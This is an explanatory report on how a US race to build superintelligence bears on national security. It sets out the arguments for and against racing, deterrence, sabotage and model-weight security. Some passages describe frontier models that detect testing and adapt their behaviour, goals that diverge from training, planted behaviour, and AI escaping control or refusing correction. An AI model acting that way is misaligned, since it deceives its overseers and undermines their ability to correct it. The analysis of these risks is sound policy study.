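# How a Race to Build Superintelligence Affects US National Security, and How AI Companies Protect Their Models

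## The companies, the race and the meaning of national security

Frontier AI companies build the most capable general-purpose AI models. The best known are the American companies OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. They compete with each other for customers, staff and chips, and also compete with Chinese companies that are some months behind. Several of them say they want to build AI far more capable than people. Many politicians and executives believe the United States must build it before China does, and treat speed as a matter of national security. Critics say that rushing endangers the country.

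### What the companies build

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI systems of its day. OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok are families of such models. In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, Helen Toner (2026) groups the inputs to a frontier model into hardware, data and algorithms. Toner leads the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, and sat on OpenAI's board from 2021 to 2023.

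The hardware is mostly specialised chips, which supply compute, the computing power that trains and runs a model. A thief who stole the chip designs could do little with them without the most advanced chip factories, nearly all of which belong to the Taiwanese firm TSMC. The data include text collections of several trillion words, examples that people write by hand for tasks a company cares about, ratings of competing answers, and text from other AI models. Algorithmic insights are the unpublished methods and know-how a company uses to design and train its models. An insight may fit into a single sentence, and researchers often carry such insights to other companies or countries when they change jobs.

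Training produces a model's weights, the file of numbers that makes up the finished model. Toner estimates that this file is several terabytes for the leading models, which makes it difficult but possible to copy out of a company. Anyone who has the weights can run and alter the model without the expert team, the months of research or the tens or hundreds of millions of dollars that went into training it. Specialists therefore generally rank the weights as the most important thing for a company to protect. A rival can also train its own model on the outputs of someone else's, a practice called distillation, which transfers some of the model's abilities but not its weights.

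Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI about as capable as human experts at nearly all cognitive tasks. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds human ability at nearly all of them. Definitions of AGI vary slightly. Toner defines it as matching experts across a wide range of fields. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) defines it as matching the most competent humans on most cognitive tasks, and notes that a few people think it has already arrived. The paper also explains why superintelligence might follow quickly. An AI that can do AI research can help build a successor that is even better at it. Researchers call a runaway version of this loop an intelligence explosion. Sceptics reply that even brilliant ideas must pass through procurement and production before they change much in the world.

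The heads of the leading companies say openly that they aim to build superintelligence. Sam Altman of OpenAI has written that the company is starting to look "beyond AGI, to superintelligence in the true sense of the word". Dario Amodei of Anthropic thought that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027. In April 2026, Toner summarized the chief executives' forecasts for AGI as two to five years away. Company heads have commercial reasons to sound confident, but Toner adds that top researchers inside and outside the companies share their view.

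Since September 2026, "superintelligence" has also had a much broader official meaning in the United States. President Trump's Executive Order 14434 told federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". *Executive Order Rebrands AI as "Super Intelligence"* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, explains that the order did not change the legal definition of AI, which covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals people set. The official term therefore includes existing software such as spam filters, while the superintelligence that the companies are trying to build does not yet exist.

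### Leading, racing, and racing to superintelligence

A lead is the time a rival would need to match the best US model. Epoch AI, a research group that scores models on a combined index of capability, found that American companies built every frontier model from 2023 to the end of 2025. Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. The closest available comparison for 2026 is Epoch AI's finding that the best open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, lagged the best closed models by an average of four months. This is a rough guide to China's position, because Chinese companies make the strongest open-weight models. More recently, *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that the gap may grow to as much as nine months, citing US export controls on chips and a crackdown on distillation.

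The length of a lead also depends on what one measures. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released a model called Kimi K3, and soon afterwards posted its weights. Moonshot claimed that it performed about as well as the best US models. Chris McGuire, interviewed in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*, called it probably the most capable Chinese model. But when the British and American governments tested its hacking ability, it scored 32.2 per cent, against an average of 76.2 per cent for top US models, as Shen (2026) reported in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*. A country could be four months behind in general ability and much further behind in the skill that matters most to its military. Public scores also leave out the models that companies use internally but have not released.

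The American advantage looks larger in compute. David Feith, a senior fellow at the Hudson Institute, a think tank, told the House intelligence committee in his testimony, *A New Counterintelligence Map for the AI Age*, that the leading American AI chips were roughly five times as powerful as China's best. He also cited estimates that the Chinese manufacturer Huawei may produce only one or two per cent as much advanced AI computing capacity as the United States in 2026.

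A company with a seven-month lead doesn't have to hurry and can spend some of that time testing or guarding its model. Competition becomes a race when the aim of being first makes competitors move faster than they otherwise would. The law firm McDermott notes in *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security* that the White House titled its July 2025 AI strategy *Winning the AI Race* and that the strategy's goals include removing "red tape and onerous regulation".

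A lead in the race can become a reason to move fast, as an episode from 2026 shows. In May, Trump called off the signing of an executive order on AI and cybersecurity. Newsday quoted him as not wanting to do anything that would "get in the way of that lead" over China. In June, he signed a narrower order. Axios reported in *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) that the earlier version had stricter requirements and that the signed order does not compel companies to share information about their latest models.

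A race to superintelligence is narrower still. Two countries can compete to put AI into factories, phones and weapons without either of them trying to build a system that surpasses people at nearly everything. American companies are trying to build such a system, but Rendall and colleagues judge that China does not yet appear determined to do so. If they are right, the term "the AI race" conflates a commercial and military contest that is certainly under way with a race to superintelligence in which American companies are so far mainly competing with each other.

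### Safety and security

A model is safe if it does no harm, and secure if no one steals it or tampers with it. A model whose weights are never stolen can still be unsafe if it helps an amateur make a biological weapon or pursues goals that its makers did not intend. Toner points out that the frontier companies' own documents describe such risks, including AI that escapes human control altogether. A model that behaves well can also be poorly secured, and a thief who takes its weights can retrain it to stop refusing harmful requests. A saboteur who reaches a model during training might also plant behaviour that its owner's safety tests miss. The security levels defined by RAND, a research organisation, measure only how strong an attacker a company can keep from its weights, so a buyer cannot use them to judge how the model behaves.

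The two aims can also conflict. Secrecy helps security, but outsiders can judge safety only if companies share information. Toner thinks the conflict is smaller than it looks. The government and the public most need to know things such as the results of tests for dangerous abilities, the goals a company trains into its models, and how much AI research is already automated. Little of that overlaps with the trade secrets a competitor would want to steal, and a company could show the most sensitive parts only to the government or an independent auditor.

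### What national security covers

People use "national security" to mean several different things, and much of the argument over AI depends on which one the speaker means. The plainest meaning is freedom from attack, whether by missiles, hackers or a new disease.

Deterrence is the ability to make a rival expect to lose more than it could gain by attacking. Between nuclear powers, it depends on weapons that would survive a first strike. Rendall and colleagues report the worry that superintelligence could find an opponent's submarines and mobile launchers, or run a missile defence that stops every missile. But they also cite the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that countermeasures could thwart such schemes even if a superintelligence devised them.

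A country also needs control over dangerous technology. For most weapons that has meant keeping them from thieves, terrorists and hostile states, but very capable AI must also be kept under human direction. Finally, a country needs constitutional government, which it could lose at home even if it were safe from every foreign enemy. Under constitutional government, elected and accountable people decide the largest questions, and nobody gains enough power to ignore them.

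A policy can serve one of these goods and harm another. Feith wants the United States to build data centres faster, partly to maintain its military superiority, which is an argument from deterrence. But Feith also describes how, on 22 July 2026, a routine transmission fault in Northern Virginia caused data centres to rapidly move about 3,800 megawatts of demand from the grid to backup generators. Voltage and frequency swung across the eastern United States, as far as Chicago, though operators kept the power on. An enemy with hidden access to enough of the power equipment could try to cause such a swing on purpose, so the data centres that support American strength also give an attacker more targets. Feith proposes to keep building and to remove foreign-controlled parts from the equipment.

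Secrecy involves a similar tradeoff. If the government moved frontier research into secure military facilities, spies would have a harder time getting to the model weights, but Congress and the public would probably know less about a technology that could reshape the country. Similarly, moving faster might produce a stronger deterrent sooner but leave less time to find out whether the new system does what its makers intend.

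### Private companies and the Manhattan Project

The usual comparison is with the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme in which the United States built the first atomic bombs. The US Army directed it, and the government set the goal, paid for the work, owned the result and decided who could know about it. Private contractors took part on the government's terms. Toner observes that the United States has historically developed technologies of such strategic importance under government sponsorship or in firms closely tied to the government, whereas frontier AI is being developed entirely within private industry, where Congress and the executive branch can see little of the work. Officials learn about the pace of progress largely when a company chooses to tell them.

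Washington has so far let the companies choose what to build and when to sell it, although a congressional commission recommended in 2024 a state programme to reach AGI, modelled on the Manhattan Project. The government acts mainly as a customer and partner. In May 2026 the Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Pentagon) announced agreements with eight AI companies to use their systems on its classified networks, according to a White House *Fact Sheet* (2026). In September Trump posted a document bearing his signature and those of leaders from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'*. Vice President JD Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them, Robles (2026) wrote in *White House unveils 'super intelligence'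 executive order and industry accord*.

State control did not keep the bomb secret, however. Feith remarks that the American nuclear monopoly lasted only as long as it took Soviet spies to penetrate the Manhattan Project. Today, the staff of frontier companies travel, publish research, change jobs and work with outside contractors and cloud providers. That openness helps American innovation, but Feith thinks it also gives foreign intelligence services many more ways to reach "strategic national assets" than they had then.

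### The dispute in outline

Trump has summed up the case for racing as "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta has stressed the importance of speeding up American innovation and slowing the country's rivals. The argument is that the most capable AI will bring military and economic power, and that the country is safer if that power is American. Feith shares the aim but insists that the United States must protect what it builds. Rendall and colleagues think the race itself is the danger, because the United States might lose it, it might set off a war, or the winner might lose control of the AI it builds. A rival that fears being overtaken may speed up or even attack. It may also get hold of a model built in haste behind weak defences, in which case American spending would have advanced China's capabilities. Companies under commercial pressure may also settle questions that belong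 to elected government, at a pace set by their competitors. The likelihood of each of these outcomes depends largely on whether companies can move fast while protecting their models, and on how China responds to what it sees them doing.

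## The case that reaching superintelligence first makes the US safer

People who want the United States to race mostly accept that superintelligence is dangerous, but they think it would be more dangerous in someone else's hands. According to The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* (2025), many American policymakers and think tanks treat the race as zero-sum, believing that whoever first reaches something like AGI will win by using it for strategic gain. The argument has five premises.

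1. Superintelligence will give its holder a decisive military advantage, meaning superiority so great that no rival, even a nuclear-armed one, could resist or deter it.
2. Someone will build superintelligence soon, whether or not the United States does.
3. Victory for an authoritarian rival would be intolerable.
4. The faster the United States goes, the more likely it is to get there first.
5. The United States can keep its own victory safe and free: it can control the AI it builds and remain a constitutional democracy.

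The conclusion that the United States should go as fast as it can depends on all five premises. If superintelligence gave only an ordinary advantage, the country could survive coming second, and it would make little sense to take grave risks to avoid that. If going faster did not improve the odds of coming first, it would add danger without any benefit. Critics who say that a race defeats its own purpose mostly dispute the premise that an American victory would be safe.

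### Three versions from 2024

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the fullest case in *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays published in June 2024. He uses the 1991 Gulf War as his example of a decisive advantage. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, roughly matched the American-led coalition in troops and tanks, and had time to dig in. The coalition destroyed that army in a 100-hour ground war, losing 31 tanks while Iraq lost 3,000 or more. Aschenbrenner attributes this to a lead of 20 to 30 years in technologies such as guided munitions and sensors. He then argues that billions of AI scientists could compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. A lead of one to three years in superintelligence might therefore be as decisive as the coalition's lead over Iraq, and if AI improved itself quickly enough, a few months might be enough.

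Aschenbrenner admits he does not know what China's leaders would do with the power of superintelligence, but he thinks the record of dictatorships is too bad to take the chance. Past dictators had to fear coups and rebellions, but one with an obedient robot police force and AI that checked every citizen for disloyalty might never lose power.

Aschenbrenner also argues that a lead gives a country time to work on safety. Controlling machines smarter than their makers may require a delay of, say, six months during an intelligence explosion, or moving much of a company's compute from capabilities to safety research. A country that is two years ahead can do this and keep its lead, but one that is only two months ahead will fear being overtaken and press on. He doubts that a treaty would hold then, because either side could gain so much by secretly breaking it. He wants the United States to win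 first and negotiate afterwards. Once China could see that it had lost, the United States would promise not to interfere in China's affairs and to share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence, in return for rules to stop dangerous AI from spreading.

Five months later, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. This was the first of its 32 recommendations, the news site MeriTalk reported. The commission defined AGI as AI that is at least as good as people in all cognitive domains and would "usurp the sharpest human minds at every task", which is close to what others call superintelligence. Jacob Helberg, a commissioner who also advised the chief executive of the defence contractor Palantir, argued that the first countries to exploit rapid technological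 change have often shifted the global balance of power. The Obsolete Newsletter's *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race* (2024) objected that the commission was calling for a militarised race on "threadbare evidence".

Dario Amodei of Anthropic had published a milder version that October, in the essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. Under his "entente strategy", a group of allied countries would scale up AI quickly and keep advanced chips from their rivals. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* (2026), authoritarian countries could then either become liberal democracies and share in AI's economic benefits, or face a superior military. Amodei hoped for an "eternal 1991", in which democracies would keep the advantage they had when the Soviet Union collapsed.

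### What officials and company leaders say now

In September 2026, amid calls for a slowdown, Trump insisted that the United States was ahead of China and would stay ahead. But officials in his administration have disagreed about what winning means. Transformer reported in May that Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, had called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong". David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, defined victory as a world that "runs on the American technology stack, rather than China's". By that definition, the United States wins by selling its chips and software as widely as possible, and it can make sense to sell chips to China too. Anyone who expects the first superintelligence to decide the contest should want to keep those chips out of China. Rendall and colleagues cite the decision to let Nvidia ship its H200 chips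 to China, under certain conditions, as a sign that Washington has not raced consistently.

Among the companies, Anthropic has stayed closest to the 2024 argument. In May 2026 it published two scenarios for the United States and China in 2028 and wrote that democracies, not authoritarian regimes, must lead in AI. By September, Amodei had changed his mind about speed, though not about China. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he called for companies to slow the rate at which they make models more capable, so that work on the risks could keep up. He wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about that summer. But he also warned that declining to build AI could simply place it in the hands of authoritarian powers. He still holds that a Chinese lead would be a grave danger, as Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, points out. Sam Altman and Elon Musk responded favourably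 to the proposal, according to Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*

### Nuclear weapons and decisive advantage

James Fearon doubts that superintelligence would give anyone a decisive military advantage. He explains why in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania. A nuclear state can destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. North Korea has 7 per cent of America's population and a tiny economy, yet its bombs make it quite secure against invasion, and they would still do so if AI made the United States vastly richer. To overcome nuclear deterrence, a country would need either to destroy all of its enemy's nuclear weapons before the enemy could use them, or to stop nearly all of those the enemy sent.

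A disarming strike would have to hit submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stockpiles at almost the same moment. Thousands of machines and people would have to perform correctly in an operation that nobody could test beforehand. AI might make the targets easier to find, but the defender could add decoys, move its forces at random, or keep missile submarines in Lake Superior or Lake Baikal, where the ships that hunt them couldn't go. Fearon also doubts that AI could reliably estimate the chance of success without real-world data, so an attacker would be risking its own cities without knowing the odds. He expects a cyberattack on the enemy's command systems to disable them only temporarily, and thinks states could cut those systems off more thoroughly from outside networks.

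Fearon thinks a perfect shield is even less likely. Some missiles can change course unpredictably, and a bomb does not have to arrive by missile. A state that feared a shield could smuggle small nuclear devices into the other country in advance, perhaps along drug-trafficking routes. Russia's worries about American missile defence appear to have contributed to its development of Poseidon, a long-range nuclear-armed torpedo.

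Aschenbrenner imagines stronger tools than these countermeasures are meant to handle, such as millions of mouse-sized drones that slip into an enemy's territory and sabotage its nuclear forces, and robot factories that produce thousands of interceptors for each incoming missile. Rendall and colleagues suggest that people may be no better at guessing what a superintelligence could do to a nuclear arsenal than gorillas are at guessing how humans might defeat them. Fearon answers that if we may assume any power that physics allows, racing stops making sense too, because no system of accountability would be secure enough for people to trust even their own government with such powers.

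The case for racing has a serious difficulty. Assuming a more powerful superintelligence makes a decisive advantage more plausible, but it also makes it harder to believe that the outcome of an American victory would stay safe and free. Under more modest assumptions, Fearon's view of nuclear deterrence is more convincing. Even on his view, AI could help China disable American forces in the western Pacific early in an attack on Taiwan, or help terrorists make biological weapons. The Taiwan case gives the United States a reason to keep up with China, but a weaker one than national survival.

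### How fast a lead turns into power

A lead in AI also takes time to become military strength. Fearon writes that even if an AI had a brilliant idea for drone swarms, someone would still have to build the factories, organise production and train the forces, and each step involves many decisions by people who want different things. He suspects that the country that best uses AI to overhaul its defence industry will gain the most militarily, and that this depends more on its government and society than on its AI. Bauschard similarly argues that Amodei never shows how a slightly better model leads to military domination, or why manufacturing, energy and alliances should count for so little. ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition* (2026) questions the assumption that the next two years will decide the contest, and points out that Anthropic's scenarios are set in 2028, later than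 Amodei's earlier forecast.

If power comes from the slow spread of AI through an economy, a lead of a few months matters little, and a country gains more by using AI more widely. Aschenbrenner replies that robots will remove much of the delay, because robot factories can build more robots and then weapons in enormous numbers. His case therefore depends on how quickly AI can transform physical industry, and rapid progress in software is only indirect evidence of that.

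### Whether China is racing to superintelligence

China's published plans say little about superintelligence. The AI+ Initiative, its most comprehensive blueprint for AI, mentions neither AGI nor superintelligence, according to Transformer. It aims to spread AI through many industries, mainly to boost the economy and cope with demographic problems. The Five-Year Plan of March 2026 says only that the country will "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". China's top economic planning body has compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet. According to *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026), Xi Jinping called for open-source development and sharing at the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference. A government that expected AI to be a decisive weapon would have good reason not to share it, but China's openness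 may partly be a way of coping with a shortage of chips, since the same study traces the growth of open AI in China alongside tightening American restrictions.

China's spending also doesn't look like an all-out race. Transformer found no concerted government move to centralise compute, which a serious state effort to build AGI would require. The Chinese company Zhipu AI raised about $2 billion from investors and its stock market listing, while Microsoft alone had invested $13 billion in OpenAI. Some prominent Chinese scientists doubt that ever-larger language models will lead to AGI, and think AI must first learn to act in the physical world.

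China may nonetheless be racing to build AGI. The heads of several Chinese AI companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, say they want to build it, and the government could be keeping a programme secret. Aschenbrenner predicted that China would start racing only later, once AI began to automate programming and revenues soared, and he thought it could catch up quickly. In the decade before he wrote, China had added roughly as much electricity capacity as the United States has in total. AI coding agents now do a crucial part of the engineering at AI companies, yet China's March 2026 plan still mentions only exploring AGI. That counts somewhat against his forecast, though Beijing could change course.

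American companies are so far racing mainly against each other, as a passage quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) also argues. If OpenAI held back, the next company to build superintelligence would most likely be another American one, subject to American law. Chinese companies are some months behind, so they would probably take the lead only if all the leading American companies slowed down for longer than that. So "someone else will build it" is a good argument against a long halt by the United States alone, but a much weaker one against a short delay that binds every American company.

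### Who spread the story of a race

Technology companies have done much to convince Washington that China is racing. *When the Chips Are Down*, an April 2026 paper by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Yi-Ling Lu, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim, traces the companies' role and is the basis for Transformer's article. In 2017, China published a plan to become a world leader in AI by 2030. That year, Altman warned American intelligence officials of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said that OpenAI would need billions of dollars from the government to compete. One of the officials came to see this as a sales pitch. In 2018, after the Cambridge Analytica data scandal, Mark Zuckerberg warned in Senate testimony that restricting innovation in areas such as facial recognition would leave Americans behind their Chinese competitors.

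Opponents of regulation used the same warning in 2024 against SB 1047, a California bill that would have required companies to test powerful models for safety before releasing them. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz funded a campaign website telling Californians that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". In its 2025 comments to the Trump administration on a national AI plan, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times and invoked it in every proposal, including one to loosen copyright rules for training data. Other major AI companies also used the language of national security in their comments, according to *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025).

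Companies use the argument that the US must win the race to support opposite policies, depending on what they sell. Anthropic wants to keep advanced chips away from China. Nvidia, which makes the chips, says that America wins by "sharing our technologies with the world".

A commercial motive does not make companies' claims about China's aims false, and Transformer accepts that some of the people who make these claims sincerely believe them. But Rendall and colleagues think the situation resembles earlier cases in which groups with inside information and something to gain exaggerated foreign threats. Officials have good reason to check the companies' claims against sources with no commercial interest.

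### Whether speed widens the lead

Going faster lengthens a lead only if the rival does not speed up as well. Aschenbrenner himself warned that American companies guarded their secrets so badly that China could steal the key methods or the model weights and match the United States without doing the research. Rivals also learn lawfully from published work and open models. The more they depend on American progress, the more they speed up when American companies do. The essay *America First* considers whether American companies could keep their lead by slowing down together, since this might also slow open models abroad, but it calls this speculation.

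It is also unclear how much speed the United States would gain by dropping safeguards. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* (2025) assumes a tenfold American advantage in compute and estimates that the concrete demands of AI safety advocates would affect the race by perhaps one or two per cent. The estimate is rough and does not cover a deliberate slowdown of the kind Amodei now wants. But if it is nearly right, access to chips affects the lead far more than safety rules do. In its scenarios, Anthropic likewise calls compute the most important ingredient of frontier AI and says that the main task is to avoid squandering the lead that democracies already have. This is an argument for export controls and only indirectly for moving faster.

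### Speed as a way to reduce uncertainty

In the same collection as Fearon, Sarah Kreps gives a different reason to move quickly. She thinks the most dangerous period is the one before AGI arrives, when governments know that something powerful is coming but cannot tell how close their rivals are. She starts from the political scientist Robert Jervis's account of the security dilemma, in which what one state does to protect itself can make others feel less safe, and they assume the worst when they cannot tell defence from attack. The United States and the Soviet Union faced deep uncertainty of this kind from 1945 to 1962, and went through crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. AI is harder to observe than missiles because much of the progress is hidden in code, data and private computing clusters. If countries got through the period before AGI quickly, they would have less time to misjudge each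 other. AGI itself could then help them simulate a crisis and foresee how the other side might interpret a move.

Kreps's argument holds only if rivals can follow each other's progress, for instance through published test results and the size of their computing clusters. She concedes that a state that opens up while its rival stays secretive may end up worse off. She also assumes that full AGI is 15 to 30 years away. If it is only a few years away, as the companies believe, the uncertain period will be short anyway, and hurrying can't shorten it much. She wants countries to treat AGI as shared infrastructure, whereas most supporters of a race want the United States to get it first and use it to dominate. The collection's editors think much depends on whether competition makes the openness her argument requires less likely.

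## The argument that a race defeats its own purpose

Supporters of a race assume that the United States could win and remain safe and free. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) challenge that assumption using the supporters' own premises. They accept that superintelligence would be as powerful as supporters believe, but argue that this power is why a race would be so dangerous. In their view, the danger increases with what the winner stands to gain, so pointing to those gains does not rebut their argument.

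Katzke and Futerman borrow two premises without defending them. The first is that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage. The second is that governments understand this, act rationally and care above all about their own survival, a view political scientists call defensive realism. Katzke and Futerman add that a decisive advantage would have to arrive suddenly. If AI improved gradually, rivals would have time to build their own systems or interfere with the leader's, and nobody would get far enough ahead. From this they derive three barriers to a country winning the race: an attack by a rival, loss of control over the AI, and a concentration of power at home that ends its democracy.

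### Attack by a threatened rival

The danger of attack follows from both premises together. Suppose China's leaders learn that an American project will soon be able to neutralise their nuclear deterrent. If they care most about survival, the project threatens them, whatever Washington says about its intentions. They would have to act before the Americans finished, because nobody can resist a decisive advantage once it exists. A full nuclear strike would be suicidal, so Katzke and Futerman think such a government might try a limited attack on data centres or chip factories, using hackers, conventional missiles or even small nuclear weapons, and hope that the United States would not escalate.

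They consider three ways the United States might escape this. China might not have noticed how important superintelligence is, but then it would not be racing, and the United States would not need to race either. The United States might hide its project, but it would struggle to conceal its electricity use, supply chains and the movements of researchers. Or China might hold back because it expected to win. But the race would then be so close that neither side could spare time for safety, and the United States would not have the comfortable lead that Aschenbrenner wants to use for safety research.

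Espionage creates a similar dilemma. If Chinese spies can steal the American project's results, China keeps pace and the United States gains no decisive advantage. If they can't, China has more reason to attack. In a middle case, China steals enough to stay close and sees no need to use force, but the United States still gains no decisive advantage.

But attacking a nuclear power is an extreme step. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either country going to war over a rival's apparently harmless research, and suspect that leaders who have never seen a superintelligence will dismiss it as science fiction. Karl Mueller, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, adds that the American AI industry is so extensive that crippling it with missiles would take more than a few small strikes, and American forces could retaliate. China might also prefer to let the United States reach AGI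 first, steal what it can, and try to make better use of the technology.

These points make an open attack on data centres unlikely in ordinary times, but they count for less in a crisis. Rendall and colleagues note that the United States was prepared to risk nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. Kennedy put the chance of nuclear war at between one in three and even, according to AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America’s National Security* (2025), a short version of *The Manhattan Trap*. Mueller mentions Japan, which started a disastrous war in 1941 out of strategic desperation. Katzke and Futerman also cite a war game about a race to superintelligence in which trailing states regularly ended up fighting. That is weak evidence, because a game built around such a race assumes a belief that real leaders may not hold.

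The argument also has an internal tension, because a decisive advantage has to arrive suddenly, but a more sudden leap gives a rival less warning. China would probably have to attack based on early signs, such as very large data centres, before it could be sure what it was preventing.

### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that the same fear could keep the peace. It calls the arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stand-off in which neither side attacks because both would be destroyed. Under this arrangement, no state tries to gain sole control of superintelligence because each expects its rivals to disable such a project before it succeeds. The paper argues that the great powers are already close to this position and can stay in it without a treaty if they all understand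 the situation.

A rival would begin with espionage. It could then turn to secret sabotage, for example by blackmailing an employee into tampering with the training data, or by having hackers degrade a training run so that the finished model performs poorly. If that failed, it could openly launch cyberattacks on a data centre's cooling or power supply, then use missiles, and finally threaten targets unrelated to AI. Burying the data centres would be a poor defence. Construction would take three to five times as long, the total cost could reach several hundred billion dollars, and insiders and hackers could still get in. To stop sabotage from growing into war, Hendrycks and colleagues want states to spell out these steps in advance, build data centres far from cities, and allow enough inspection for rivals to tell a dangerous project from one that only serves consumers.

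The scheme depends on each side knowing when the other is getting close, and this may be its weakest point. Mueller expects outsiders to struggle to track progress towards AGI precisely, and Rendall and colleagues note that even direct assessments of what an AI can do are often wrong. Miles Brundage, another contributor to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, doubts that outward signs alone would show whether a company was using its compute for authorised work. A government that cannot tell how close its rival is may attack a harmless project or act too late.

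Hendrycks and colleagues answer that spying on AI companies is easy. They write that a single undiscovered flaw in the messaging program Slack or in the iPhone would be enough to spy on most of them. They also think the threat of sabotage would give states the leverage to demand inspections. But if the stand-off relies on espionage, companies must remain easy to penetrate. If a company learned to keep foreign spies out, rivals would no longer know what it was doing and might act early out of alarm.

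It is also unclear whether states would carry out the threat. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that Bertrand Russell proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. Neither attack took place, although neither target had nuclear weapons when an attack was first suggested. Secret sabotage is less risky, but Mueller points out that attacks small enough to hide may do only limited damage. However, he thinks the prospect of retaliation in kind might not deter a state that was losing the race, since it would be sacrificing a weaker AI programme to wreck a stronger one.

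### Loss of control

A country that avoided attack would still have to control the superintelligence it had built. People lose control of an AI when they can no longer constrain what it does, even if it acts against their intentions. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely this is in general, but they argue that it becomes both more harmful and more likely if superintelligence brings a decisive military advantage. An AI that could defeat the armed forces of the great powers could also defeat those of the country that made it. Loss of control becomes more likely because the advantage requires a sudden leap in capability, perhaps after AI systems take over AI research. Methods that control one generation of models might fail on a far more capable one, and researchers would have very little time to find new methods. A race shortens that time further and draws people and compute away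 from safety work.

Hendrycks and colleagues give an example of such a leap, in which 10,000 copies of an AI each do world-class AI research at 100 times human speed. Even if the copies only sped up overall progress tenfold, a decade of AI development would fit into a year. They think a country that ran this process at full speed, with the best safeguards available when they wrote, would probably lose control of it. They fear officials might accept a risk of 10 per cent or more to avoid falling behind a rival. Before the first atomic test, by contrast, the physicist Arthur Compton set the acceptable chance of igniting the atmosphere at three in a million.

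The technical worry is that training rewards a model's behaviour but reveals little about the goals behind it. Rendall and colleagues explain that many different goals can produce the same good behaviour in training and very different behaviour afterwards. Testing may not expose the difference, because frontier models can often tell when they are being tested and sometimes adapt their behaviour. In a 2023 survey that Rendall and colleagues cite, 40 per cent of AI researchers saw at least a 50 per cent chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043, though such an AI need not be superintelligent or beyond human control.

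It may still be possible to control superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues quote a 2023 review of the evidence by Rose Hadshar, who found it hard to be extremely confident either that power-seeking AI poses a large risk to human survival or that it poses none. If progress is slow enough, engineers can correct the faults of each generation before they build the next. But supporters of a race can't easily rely on slow progress, because it would also give rivals time to catch up, leaving no decisive advantage to race for.

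Supporters of a race can rely on Aschenbrenner's plan to build up a lead and use part of it to make AI safer. Rendall and colleagues doubt that this would work. The United States would have to reach superintelligence without provoking a war, then persuade or force China to accept its safety rules. It would also have to care enough about safety to use its lead this way, and they see little sign of that in the Trump administration. The plan is possible, but after years of hurrying, the government would have to stop when it is hardest to do so.

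### Power at home

The third barrier follows from the premise that superintelligence would give a decisive advantage, because anyone who controlled an AI that could overpower foreign armies would also have an overwhelming advantage over American institutions. Katzke and Futerman note that this might be a company, the head of a project or one part of the national security establishment, and that a coup would become far more likely. Unlike human soldiers, who can refuse an illegal order, an AI that simply followed its operators' instructions would carry it out. The AI Frontiers article questions how Congress could oversee an agency with such a system, or how a court could enforce a ruling against it. A race adds to the danger because a fast, secret project leaves the public no chance to decide who should control the result.

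A democracy could try to constrain its own project by passing laws before the system exists. These laws could require the AI to refuse unlawful orders and divide control among several institutions so that none could use the system alone. Katzke and Futerman accept that a superintelligence might be designed to put constitutional principles above its operators' instructions, but they are not sure that any design would be compatible with democracy. They also doubt that there would be time. Someone would have to decide which principles the AI should follow and who could change them, which requires political philosophers and ethicists as well as engineers. The design also poses a technical problem, because an AI that can refuse its operators' orders may also refuse to let them correct it.

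Supporters of a race might say that even a damaged American democracy would be better than a Chinese victory. Katzke and Futerman agree that a world dominated by the United States would be preferable to one dominated by China or Russia, provided the United States remains a liberal democracy. They argue that winning the race puts that condition at risk. The United States has more control over this barrier than over the others, because it can make laws for its own project without anyone else's consent.

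### A version with fewer assumptions

Rendall and colleagues also worry about war and loss of control, but their third risk is that a rival might win. They mention the danger of an American dictator only in passing, as an objection to Aschenbrenner. They also ask how likely each of the racers' premises is, rather than granting them, and often find the answer uncertain.

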